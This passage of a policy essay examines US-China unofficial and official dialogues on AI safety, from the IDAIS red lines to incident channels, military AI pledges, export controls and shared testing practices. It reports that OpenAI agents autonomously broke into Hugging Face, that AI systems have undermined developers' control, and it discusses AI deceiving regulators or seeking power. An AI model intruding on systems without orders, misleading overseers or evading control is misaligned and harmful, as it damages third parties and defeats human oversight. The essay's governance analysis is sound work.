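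The Beijing statement is probably the best known, because it names particular things that AI should never do. The signatories proposed five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
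- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The line on deception protects the others, because a safety test is of little use if the model can hide its abilities. The lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, while the line on power-seeking concerns what it does. Developers can test for an ability before release, so they can detect a problem before anyone is hurt. But a line based on ability would also rule out a model that could carry out a serious attack and has never tried to, including one a company uses to find weaknesses in its own network.

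All five lines are open to interpretation. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without orders from anyone, but OpenAI could argue that the losses from the cyberattack were not "serious". Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are also vague. This vagueness may have helped scientists from several countries to sign after two days of talks. A government would have to replace those words with test results and thresholds to enforce the lines.

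In Venice, the signatories turned to enforcement. Under their statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. An international body could later set common standards, and countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting them. In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai found the statement strong on remedies but relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

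That criticism applies less to the later statements. In Shanghai the scientists focused on deception and gave examples of AI systems that had already undermined their developers' attempts to control them. Sixteen months earlier, the group had treated such behaviour mainly as something to prevent. More than 20 experts signed the Shanghai statement, according to TMTPost.

In London the main subject changed from AI systems escaping control to people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predict that within a year people with very few resources will gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact instead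 of relying on voluntary promises. For biology, they recommend compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and removing the most dangerous knowledge from open-weight models' training data.

Two rival governments can unite more easily against terrorists and criminals than against a hypothetical runaway AI, so the change of subject makes political sense. But the recommendations would be uncomfortable for both countries, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and the American scheme for testing new models is voluntary. The prediction is specific enough to check in the spring of 2027.

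### Other dialogues

Neither of these dialogues includes many people from the leading American AI companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only such signatory on the IDAIS page's list, which mostly covers the first three meetings. In 2023, the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, tried to fill this gap by bringing staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere to two meetings in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024.

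The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, works on military AI. In 2021 it published a draft code of conduct that grew out of talks among American, Chinese and other experts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies are older institutions that each run several dialogues and treat AI as one subject among many. Samm Sacks's trips to Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 show that private meetings on AI continued while the governments prepared their own.

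Singapore also provides a meeting place. Participants in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Hu Naying of the Chinese state think tank CAICT, and staff of Singapore's digital ministry. Because serving officials take part, it is closer to Track 1.5 than Track II. It may be neither, since the participants come from many countries and US-China rivalry is not the main subject.

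The organisers of these dialogues also meet between the main events. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Private talks and public statements

The Brookings teams don't have to produce a text that everyone will sign, so they can spend a whole meeting on a disagreement. They can also return to it later, since many of the same people come back. But a sceptic has very little to examine, because any evidence that the memos on failure modes changed someone's mind is in private files and in the memories of people who want the dialogue to continue.

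Anyone can read an IDAIS statement, quote it to a minister or check its predictions. It can also create the common knowledge that cooperation depends on, because Chinese and American scientists sign the same words in public. But scientists who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to attend or sign, so a statement shows that prominent people in both countries share a worry, but not how many of their colleagues do. Americans are also a small minority of the signatories. The IDAIS page lists 25 people who signed in Beijing, of whom 13 came from China and only a handful worked at American institutions.

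Guest and colleagues advise organisers of AI safety dialogues to spend little time on military uses, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. The Brookings dialogue spends much of its time on military uses, though Schneider's scenarios reduce this problem by hiding which country is which. The advice suits meetings of scientists, who know a lot about how models fail and little about nuclear command. Security experts have the opposite strengths, so both kinds of dialogue are worth keeping.

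The Brookings dialogue and IDAIS are also connected. Fu Ying helped start the Brookings dialogue and signed at least three IDAIS statements. The Berggruen Institute has funded the Brookings dialogue and co-hosted an IDAIS meeting. These ties help ideas spread between the groups, but they also make agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### How independent the Chinese participants are

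Fu Ying's career shows why it is hard to call the Chinese side unofficial. She had been an ambassador and a vice foreign minister, and when the Brookings dialogue began she was vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's national legislature. Strictly speaking, any meeting she attended while in that post was Track 1.5. Most Chinese participants are less prominent, but as Guest and colleagues point out, the state probably has more political influence over universities and companies in China than in the United States.

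This weakens the claim that the dialogues are unofficial. Chinese participants may hold back doubts about their government's policy, so the Americans learn less than they think. And if the Americans assume that every Chinese speaker represents Beijing, they may mistake a tentative idea for an offer. Edelman sees governments' ability to deny any connection with the results as a main attraction of Track II, but Beijing would find it hard to disown an idea from someone everybody regards as its messenger.

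The counterargument is that people close to a government can reach it. After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. They met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. TMTPost reports that Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had just signed the Shanghai statement, on 24 July. AI Safety in China says that Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings in China. Foreign scientists without well-connected Chinese colleagues would have had more trouble getting such meetings.

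A Nobel laureate's access to officials resembles the access Soviet scientists at Pugwash had to their own leaders, though a polite reception does not mean the officials have adopted his proposals.

The American side isn't independent of government either. Kahl, Edelman and Hass all worked in recent administrations, and people like them often return to government. The main difference is that former American officials can publicly attack the president's policy and keep their think tank jobs, while a Chinese professor who attacked the Party's policy would be taking a serious risk.

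Guest and colleagues recommend ensuring that participants understand how much influence the others have. Otherwise trust may suffer when a company or ministry does something that its own participants had argued against. In some cases, checking claims may work better than judging the people who make them. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues that the Cold War powers could agree on arms control without first trusting each other, because seismometers and satellites let each side check on the other. She wants rigorous tests of a model's most troubling capabilities before release. If both countries could see credible test results, it would matter less whether the engineer presenting them spoke for himself. AI testing can't yet provide that much certainty, so participants still have to judge one another.

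### The 2023 recommendations in practice

Guest and colleagues published their manual for organisers on 31 October 2023, the day of the first IDAIS meeting. One of the three, Heide, had helped develop that meeting, so the manual is partly the work of someone planning the kind of event it recommends. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The manual draws on Pugwash, on handbooks about Track II and on a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists set safety rules for genetic engineering. Most of its advice involves tradeoffs, and later dialogues show how organisers have handled them.

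The manual recommends money from foundations that neither country associates with a political party or with a hard or soft line towards the other, but this rules out many of the people most willing to pay. The Safe AI Forum refuses company money, which helps it avoid looking like a lobbyist but cuts it off from the industry with the most to spend. The Brookings dialogue depends partly on Andrew Forrest, the Australian who founded Minderoo. Forrest told the January 2025 event that he wants AI to spare civilians in war. But he made his fortune mining iron ore, most of which goes to China, and a hostile senator could use that against the dialogue, much as others used Cyrus Eaton's friendship with Khrushchev.

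Confidentiality helps people speak freely and makes a good idea less likely to be rejected because of who proposed it, but it also makes participants less accountable for what they say. Hiding their names lowers the political risk but loses the authority that famous names bring. Paul Berg, the main organiser at Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made the results more legitimate because nobody could call it a secret meeting. According to the manual, privacy usually matters more in the kind of dialogue it covers, and organisers probably couldn't hide the guest list from governments anyway. IDAIS names its signatories but keeps the discussions private, which seems a sensible compromise for scientists whose fame is part of their influence.

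Keeping the same participants builds trust, but AI changes so quickly that a group chosen in 2019 could easily lack anyone who understands today's AI agents. Tsinghua's centre handles this by keeping a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts, who meet among themselves and contribute even when they don't travel. The few familiar people who go to each round can then draw on up-to-date advice.

Guests from third countries make a meeting look less confrontational and bring expertise of their own. But a wider range of participants makes agreement harder, and many of the best-qualified guests come from allies of the United States. The manual cites a ranking of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, in which India was the only country besides China and the United States that was not a clear American ally. Organisers can invite people from neutral countries to restore the balance, but fewer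 of them will have the right background. IDAIS instead included Canadians and Britons and invited many Chinese participants.

Language is an easier problem to solve, though every solution has a drawback. If organisers invite only people with fluent English, they exclude some good Chinese researchers. Interpreters slow the conversation down and need to understand machine learning as well as both languages. A glossary helps everyone, but the Brookings dialogue had been running for nearly five years when its glossary appeared.

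Besides neutral ground, the manual recommends time for shared meals and excursions. Meserole also stresses dinners and side conversations, and thinks friendships from the early rounds helped the group survive the move online. Neutral ground keeps participants away from officials, a drawback the manual doesn't dwell on. IDAIS has met twice in China, where the scientists could take their statement straight to senior officials, but never in the United States. This leaves the participants without the same access in Washington and gives American critics a reason to call it unbalanced.

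### Risks to the people who take part

The most likely harm to participants is to their reputations. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may regard a meeting with Chinese experts as improper contact with an adversary, which could damage careers. This could also set back work on AI safety, because developers and governments will hear less from the people most worried about it if those people lose influence. Organisers can invite people with a range of views on China, including hawks, so that the group is harder to dismiss as naive. This works less well if they keep the guest list secret.

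Officials may also accuse participants of conducting their own foreign policy. The Logan Act makes unauthorised negotiation a crime, but in more than two centuries prosecutors have brought only two indictments under it and won no convictions. Export control law is a more realistic worry, because the United States can treat revealing controlled technology to a foreigner in conversation as an export, though the rules exempt published research. Chinese participants face vaguer laws. In 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to include obtaining any documents or data related to national security and interests, and an engineer may not know whether an unpublished test result counts.

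Intelligence services have an obvious interest in these meetings because the participants know valuable secrets and want to build relationships. They also use research institutes as cover. In 2018, a jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of spying. He had passed secrets to a man who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Most scholars at the academy are who they say they are, but an American who gets a friendly message from one of them has reason to be careful.

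One danger for participants is detention. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat working for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, and held him for more than 1,000 days. Beijing accused him of spying, but Western governments saw the arrest as retaliation for Canada's detention of an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese experts have similar fears about the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling there, partly in case American officials detained them.

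Guest and colleagues worry about "capabilities diffusion", in which participants accidentally pass on knowledge of how to build more powerful AI. A company that shares this worry may keep its researchers away, and the dialogue then loses the people who know most about how the newest models behave. Organisers can prohibit sharing technical details and choose participants who are likely to comply, but a company has to decide whether to trust those rules before it knows who else will attend.

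## From private meetings to official agreements

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at five or more summits. Their officials also held two rounds of talks on AI and scheduled a third for 27 November 2026. Some participants in Track II dialogues believe their private discussions helped bring about parts of this. Knowing exactly what the governments agreed helps to test that belief, because each government's later account doesn't always match the agreement.

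### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. The only round of Biden's presidency took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation. Diplomats from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

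Each government issued its own readout of the discussion. The Americans called it "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The Chinese also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rule-making, which the Americans did not endorse.

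The talks produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes this to the mismatch between the two delegations, as does the Project Syndicate essay. Geopolitechs judges Geneva less harshly, describing it as a preparatory meeting. But a preparatory meeting is useful mainly if another follows, and more than two years passed before officials met again.

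Biden and Xi made more progress on one narrow point at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover AI systems that might warn of an attack or recommend a response, so a person could still order a launch because of a machine's mistake. It also gives neither country a way to check whether the other is complying.

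### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef plants, but not AI. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, though he found it "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

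Officials held the first round in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said they had agreed to set up a dialogue and the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said export controls were not on the agenda for AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry considered the dialogue already begun and described the session as the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

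Under this arrangement, the officials who negotiate tariffs also handle AI. The AI talks are now part of a regular series of meetings, which the Geneva talks never were. But trade negotiators don't specialise in how AI models fail, and a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together as the seventh item.

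The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly over the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

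More seriously, neither announcement defines "incident". In New York, Bessent had spoken of national security incidents, but the texts from Washington refer to AI or SI incidents in general. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Hugging Face, a private company. That attack would count under the broader wording but might not under the narrower one.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He spoke of exchanging testing practices and alerting each other to incidents, which is much more specific than discussing "risks and benefits". *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the next round, which the two teams were preparing through the trade mechanism, partly online.

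Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording is broader, because "any" military decision would include an air-defence gun firing at a single drone, but a "major" operation would not.

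The Chinese account does not include a military promise. According to the Xinhua summary in Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi may well have agreed in conversation, but a promise that only the American side has described is weaker than the statement on nuclear weapons that both leaders affirmed in Lima.

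The scope of the promise has practical consequences for both armed forces. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Trump and Xi have another chance to put something in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

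### Shanahan's claim about the nuclear statement

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in dialogues on military AI, said in the NPR report on KPBS that the Lima statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level. The report's own summary of his view, that informal discussions "helped tee up" the agreement, is milder and much easier to defend.

Some evidence supports the view that private meetings influenced the official agreement. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams, who had met since 2019, agreed on the same principle, and several participants had worked in government or advised it. China's position also changed. GZERO Media reported that Beijing had resisted making a public declaration until Lima, and had resisted nuclear arms talks for months. Private discussions among experts could have contributed to the change by making the idea familiar and less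 suspicious.

The main rival explanation is that ordinary diplomacy produced the agreement. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls more than a year of official negotiation over that one sentence. The Pentagon had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and in October 2024 the Biden administration also barred the use of AI to get around launch procedures. Washington therefore did not need Track II to persuade it, and already had a position to press on Beijing. Xi probably gave up little by agreeing, since there is no sign that China planned to let AI launch its missiles, and the agreement gave both leaders a result to announce at their last meeting.

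Shanahan's claim therefore depends on what happened inside the Chinese government, which an American participant was badly placed to see. Like most claims of this kind, it lacks a Chinese memo or an official's account connecting the dialogues to the decision. The subject, the timing and the people involved make a moderately strong case that Track II helped, but the case that the statement would have been impossible without it is weak.

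### Beran's account of the military talks

Sarah Beran makes a smaller claim and was in a better position to know. She says that after China cut off military talks in 2022, her side used Track II meetings to float ideas about the level at which the talks might resume and the topics they might cover. Officials then negotiated the terms themselves. She is describing her own government's conduct, so her account is fairly strong evidence that Washington used unofficial meetings this way. However, she is also the incoming president of an organisation that runs such meetings, which gives her some reason to present them favourably.

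Evidence that the meetings affected the outcome is much weaker. In August 2022 China cancelled telephone calls between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to restore all three, along with contact between senior military leaders. The agreement looks mostly like a return to the old arrangement, so it gives little sign that Track II participants helped to design something new.

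The timing has other explanations. Beijing had refused a meeting between defence ministers while its minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, and it removed him in October 2023, a few weeks before the summit. Both governments also wanted the summit to go well. The unofficial meetings may have saved the negotiators some time by showing which proposals Beijing would reject, but Beran doesn't say which ideas the Chinese participants accepted or changed.

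Her account is therefore strong evidence that officials used Track II, but only weak evidence that it changed the result. It also concerns conventional military contacts, although the lesson could apply to AI. In September 2026, after the talks had been restored, the two countries were still working on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Xinhua listed a memorandum on the subject that the two militaries had yet to conclude.

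The new incident channel is a third possible case. Scientists at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for emergency agreements between countries in September 2024, two years before the governments acted. But the channel only loosely resembles that proposal, and events in 2026 explain the decision better. In May, Bessent had pointed to the sudden jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Hugging Face breach in July gave both governments an example of an incident they would want to hear about. Track II influence is also less likely because the Trump administration, which set up the channel, engages less with the dialogues than its predecessors did, according to some participants quoted by KPBS.

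Official statements can also shape private meetings. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Beran said that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations was planning its next meeting around whatever the two presidents said together. Experts on both sides can discuss a subject more safely once their leaders have endorsed it, and for Chinese participants that endorsement may be close to a requirement.

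### What stands in the way

Informal talks need both governments to be willing to listen. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that such talks can "buy time" and prepare for official contact, but won't solve the largest problems by themselves. He also saw a "vacuum" of leadership. The September summit, held a week later, partly addressed his concern by creating a dialogue and a channel. It did not create a way for the results of unofficial meetings to reach the officials who run the new dialogue and channel.

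Neither government wants to slow AI down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese did not put it that way, but their foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls to pace development as "fear-mongering". NPR reported that a push by American AI companies for a global slowdown had been poorly received in China. A Track II group can still discuss a slowdown, and perhaps should, but for now it has no official who could use a plan for one. Better tests and faster warnings are more likely to be adopted because neither requires a country to stop building AI.

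In his speech at the APEC summit, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and said that the United States would not let it happen, Interfax-Ukraine reported. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These remarks are consistent if he accepts a limited arrangement between the two countries but rejects an international authority. They leave much less room for rules made through the United Nations, which China prefers.

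Some participants hope to bypass the federal government. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that his state could build trust and try out arrangements first, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天. The idea has some precedent, since California has signed climate agreements with Chinese authorities, and many of the leading American AI companies are based there. But a state cannot share classified warnings or represent the armed forces, and the federal government would have to tolerate its efforts.

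Export controls are the most persistent obstacle. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not import. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

The controls damage the AI talks by strengthening Chinese suspicion that American concern about safety is a pretext, and by tempting Beijing to demand chips in exchange for cooperation. Singer calls this bargain "chips for safety" and thinks Washington should reject it, as it did in 2024. The Americans would find it hard to accept in any case, since officials who see chips as the basis of their lead would be giving up a measurable advantage for a promise about conduct that they can't easily check.

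Even so, the controls have not stopped the talks. When Xi received Trump three days after the new rules, he called for closer coordination on AI safety. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the May summit noted that Washington had also eased its controls on some chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Bessent says that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own. Keeping chips off the AI agenda, as Greer said the two sides did in New York, may be the best available arrangement, but it lasts only as long as Beijing agrees to it.

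### What Track II is for once officials are talking

With an official channel, the two governments no longer need Track II academics to find out whether the other side is willing to discuss AI at all. They still need help with the details, because little of the channel has been put into practice and the officials in charge of it are trade negotiators.

The most immediate use of Track II dialogues is to prepare agendas for official talks. The 玉渊谭天 article, based on conversations with a core participant in US–China Track II dialogues and people close to the Chinese negotiating team, lists questions for the November round. The two countries would have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

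Experts could work through such questions using a real case. Suppose a rule had required each government to notify the other within 24 hours of an incident. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, so nobody could have met the deadline. If the 24 hours began when a developer discovered its own involvement, the deadline could have been met, but the warning would have come about a week after the attack ended. A third rule could require an early notice stating only that an attack is under way and its origin is unknown. Engineers and former officials could compare these rules in an afternoon without committing either government to any of them.

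Track II can also take up subjects that the official dialogue avoids, most obviously military AI. The trade mechanism is an odd place to discuss it, and the Shenzhen understanding left its key terms undefined. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have already practised with such scenarios. They could go through a list of military decisions and ask which are "major", and what a human would have to know and do for their involvement to be meaningful. Track II participants can also discuss export controls, which they can't change, and explain which safety work the controls obstruct.

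Unofficial meetings risk becoming an audience for official positions. On 12 November the Chinese Communist Party's international department took part in a "political dialogue" in Beijing with Americans from political parties, business and the strategic community, according to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi met the American participants the next day and called for more cooperation on AI. Such events let Beijing reach influential Americans outside government. But experts who spend their visit listening to a minister state his policy have less time to work on problems with their Chinese counterparts.

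The strongest reason to keep Track II going is that official talks break down. Between the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the New York round in September 2026, the governments held no dedicated talks on AI. During those 28 months, the scientists held dialogues in Venice, Shanghai and London, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting. So people on both sides still knew one another when official interest returned, whether or not officials used those contacts.

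The official AI dialogue could plausibly break down again. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the AI dialogue is part of the same process as the trade talks. Unofficial meetings have their own organisers and funding, so they could continue if that process stopped. A crisis could still disrupt them, since governments can refuse visas or tell their citizens not to travel. Organisers could prepare by agreeing now on a neutral place to meet and on who would call whom if official contact stopped.

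## Finding shared safety practices without giving away capabilities

If the United States and China are to exchange practices for testing AI, as Bessent says they will, someone has to decide which ones to share and in how much detail. Track II participants could help, but they would have to answer critics who say that any useful conversation about AI safety also helps a rival build better AI.

### What a best practice is

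A best practice, in this debate, is something a developer does to lower the risk from its AI systems that experts think other developers should do too. In 2023 the researcher Jonas Schuett and his colleagues surveyed 51 experts about what leading AI companies should do. Guest and Williams pick out five practices that had particularly high support:

- **Pre-deployment risk assessment.** Before releasing a powerful model, the developer works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.
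- **Dangerous-capability evaluations.** The developer tests whether the model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as manipulating people.
- **Third-party audits.** Outsiders examine the model before release, so the developer isn't the only judge of its own work.
- **Red teaming.** Outside testers attack the model to see whether they can make it misbehave.
- **Limits after release.** The developer restricts who can use the model, what they can use it for, and whether it can reach the internet.

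These descriptions are so broad that two developers can both say they use outside auditors and be doing very different things. An audit could mean a week of typing questions into a chatbot or months of access to a model's inner workings.

Participants in informal talks could help settle such details by comparing their experience. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, made a similar comparison by survey, asking several developers whether they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that went through the final round of safety tests. OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) all said yes, but OpenAI added that it had run its tests on an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Whether that counts as testing the released model depends on what the practice requires. A Track II group could quickly agree on an answer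 without anyone disclosing how a model scored.

Talks can also bring out practices that only one side knows. Guest and Williams note that the 2023 survey seems to have included only experts from Western institutions, so it may have missed good ideas from China. A policy that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 may contain one such idea. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek plans to switch off its online service's protections when it tests any model it might offer for download, because people who run their own copy won't have them. Developers that keep their weights private have less need for this test, but they would need it if somebody stole the weights.

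### How a meeting could help a rival

Guest and Williams focus on the two harms they expect to worry policymakers most. One is what they call "proliferation", which means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability has both civilian and military uses, or more broadly both beneficial and harmful ones. For example, the ability to write sophisticated code helps both programmers and hackers.

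Suppose an American engineer wants to help Chinese developers avoid accidents, so she describes an unpublished way of training a model to follow its operator's wishes more closely. Her listeners could also use the method to build better products and weapons, since both improve when a model does what its operator wants. She could do similar damage by explaining in detail how her company audits its models, if the explanation revealed how they work or what data they learned from. Guest and Williams add that proliferation can make accidents more likely, because it narrows the gap between competitors and increases the number of developers who might be careless.

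The other harm is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a meeting reveals how strong a country's or company's AI is when its government would rather keep that secret. A participant might reveal this deliberately, to build trust, or without noticing. If he mentions that his company has started testing whether its models could help someone make a pathogen, his listeners may conclude that the models have become good at biology. They could be wrong, since a cautious company tests early. A sudden tightening of safety measures can give the same impression.

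A rival could use such information to avoid competing where the other country is strong, or to attack where it is weak. It might also act more boldly once it is less uncertain about what it faces. Guest and Williams treat these national security concerns as a firmer reason for caution than the effect on racing, on which formal models give conflicting results. They consider only what participants say about topics on the agenda. Guarding against espionage through informal contact, such as a spy befriending an engineer over dinner, requires other measures.

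### Two questions for any topic

Guest and Williams apply roughly the same two conditions to one theme after another, and together these make a usable test for any agenda item:

1. Does the discussion need technical details of AI systems that are not public?
2. Does it need information about how capable anyone's AI is that is not public?

If the answer to both questions is no, the topic is unlikely to do either kind of harm. A yes to the first suggests a risk of proliferation, and a yes to the second suggests a risk of unintended disclosure. Organisers can often narrow a topic that fails the test so that it passes, because most subjects can be discussed at several levels of detail. The table applies the test to the seven themes that Guest and Williams cover.

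| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company governance | Lessons from using a practice; comparing safety frameworks | Audit details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| National governance | What each country has learned from regulating AI | Setting priorities on the basis of unreleased models |
| International governance | Which risks need joint action; what complying with a red line means | Evidence from unreleased models about coming dangers |
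| Non-proliferation | When researchers should hold back risky findings | How a company protects its model weights |
| Safety risks | Pathways to catastrophe; the meaning of published research | New problems seen in an unreleased model |
| Technical safety methods | Methods that do little to make models more useful | Methods that make models much more useful |
| Model evaluations | Auditors' access and independence; tests for evading oversight | Tests of offensive capabilities |

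The table shows that the first question is a little too strict. Guest and Williams would let participants share some unpublished technical findings, provided these don't help anyone build a more capable or dangerous system. Organisers are still safer starting with the strict version and then arguing for exceptions.

The non-proliferation theme is about keeping dangerous AI from third parties such as terrorists, not about American efforts to keep chips from China. In 2024, Guest and Williams couldn't tell how much Beijing would care about it. China worried about criminals and terrorists and belonged to nuclear non-proliferation agreements, but it also insisted that all countries had an equal right to develop AI. DeepSeek's new policy shows that one of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models now accepts that some models may be too dangerous to give away, though it doesn't settle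 the government's position.

### Comparing safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling the risks of its most advanced models. It usually lists the dangers the developer will test for and describes how the developer will respond if a model proves dangerous. Because these frameworks are public, a group can compare them without anyone revealing secrets.

Developers' safety frameworks offer plenty to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require tests, and how much buffer they leave between a model's test results and the danger threshold. The buffer matters because a model can improve between tests. Some developers commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause development.

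DeepSeek's policy shows what such a comparison could teach. It sorts unreleased models into three levels, which the Russian business outlet Inc. (2026) describes as follows:

- **L1** models are weaker than the best open models in the relevant area of risk. DeepSeek can publish their weights after standard checks.
- **L2** models match or beat the best open models but are weaker than the best closed ones. They need a further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee.
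- **L3** models match or beat the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

These levels depend on what competitors have done. If another company published a model that was very good at hacking, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker hacking model as L1 and argue that publishing it adds little to the existing danger. Anthropic and OpenAI instead tied their early frameworks to specific levels of capability, which do not change when a competitor is careless. But a company that holds back while its rivals publish loses customers and may not prevent much harm. Participants could usefully debate this using only public documents.

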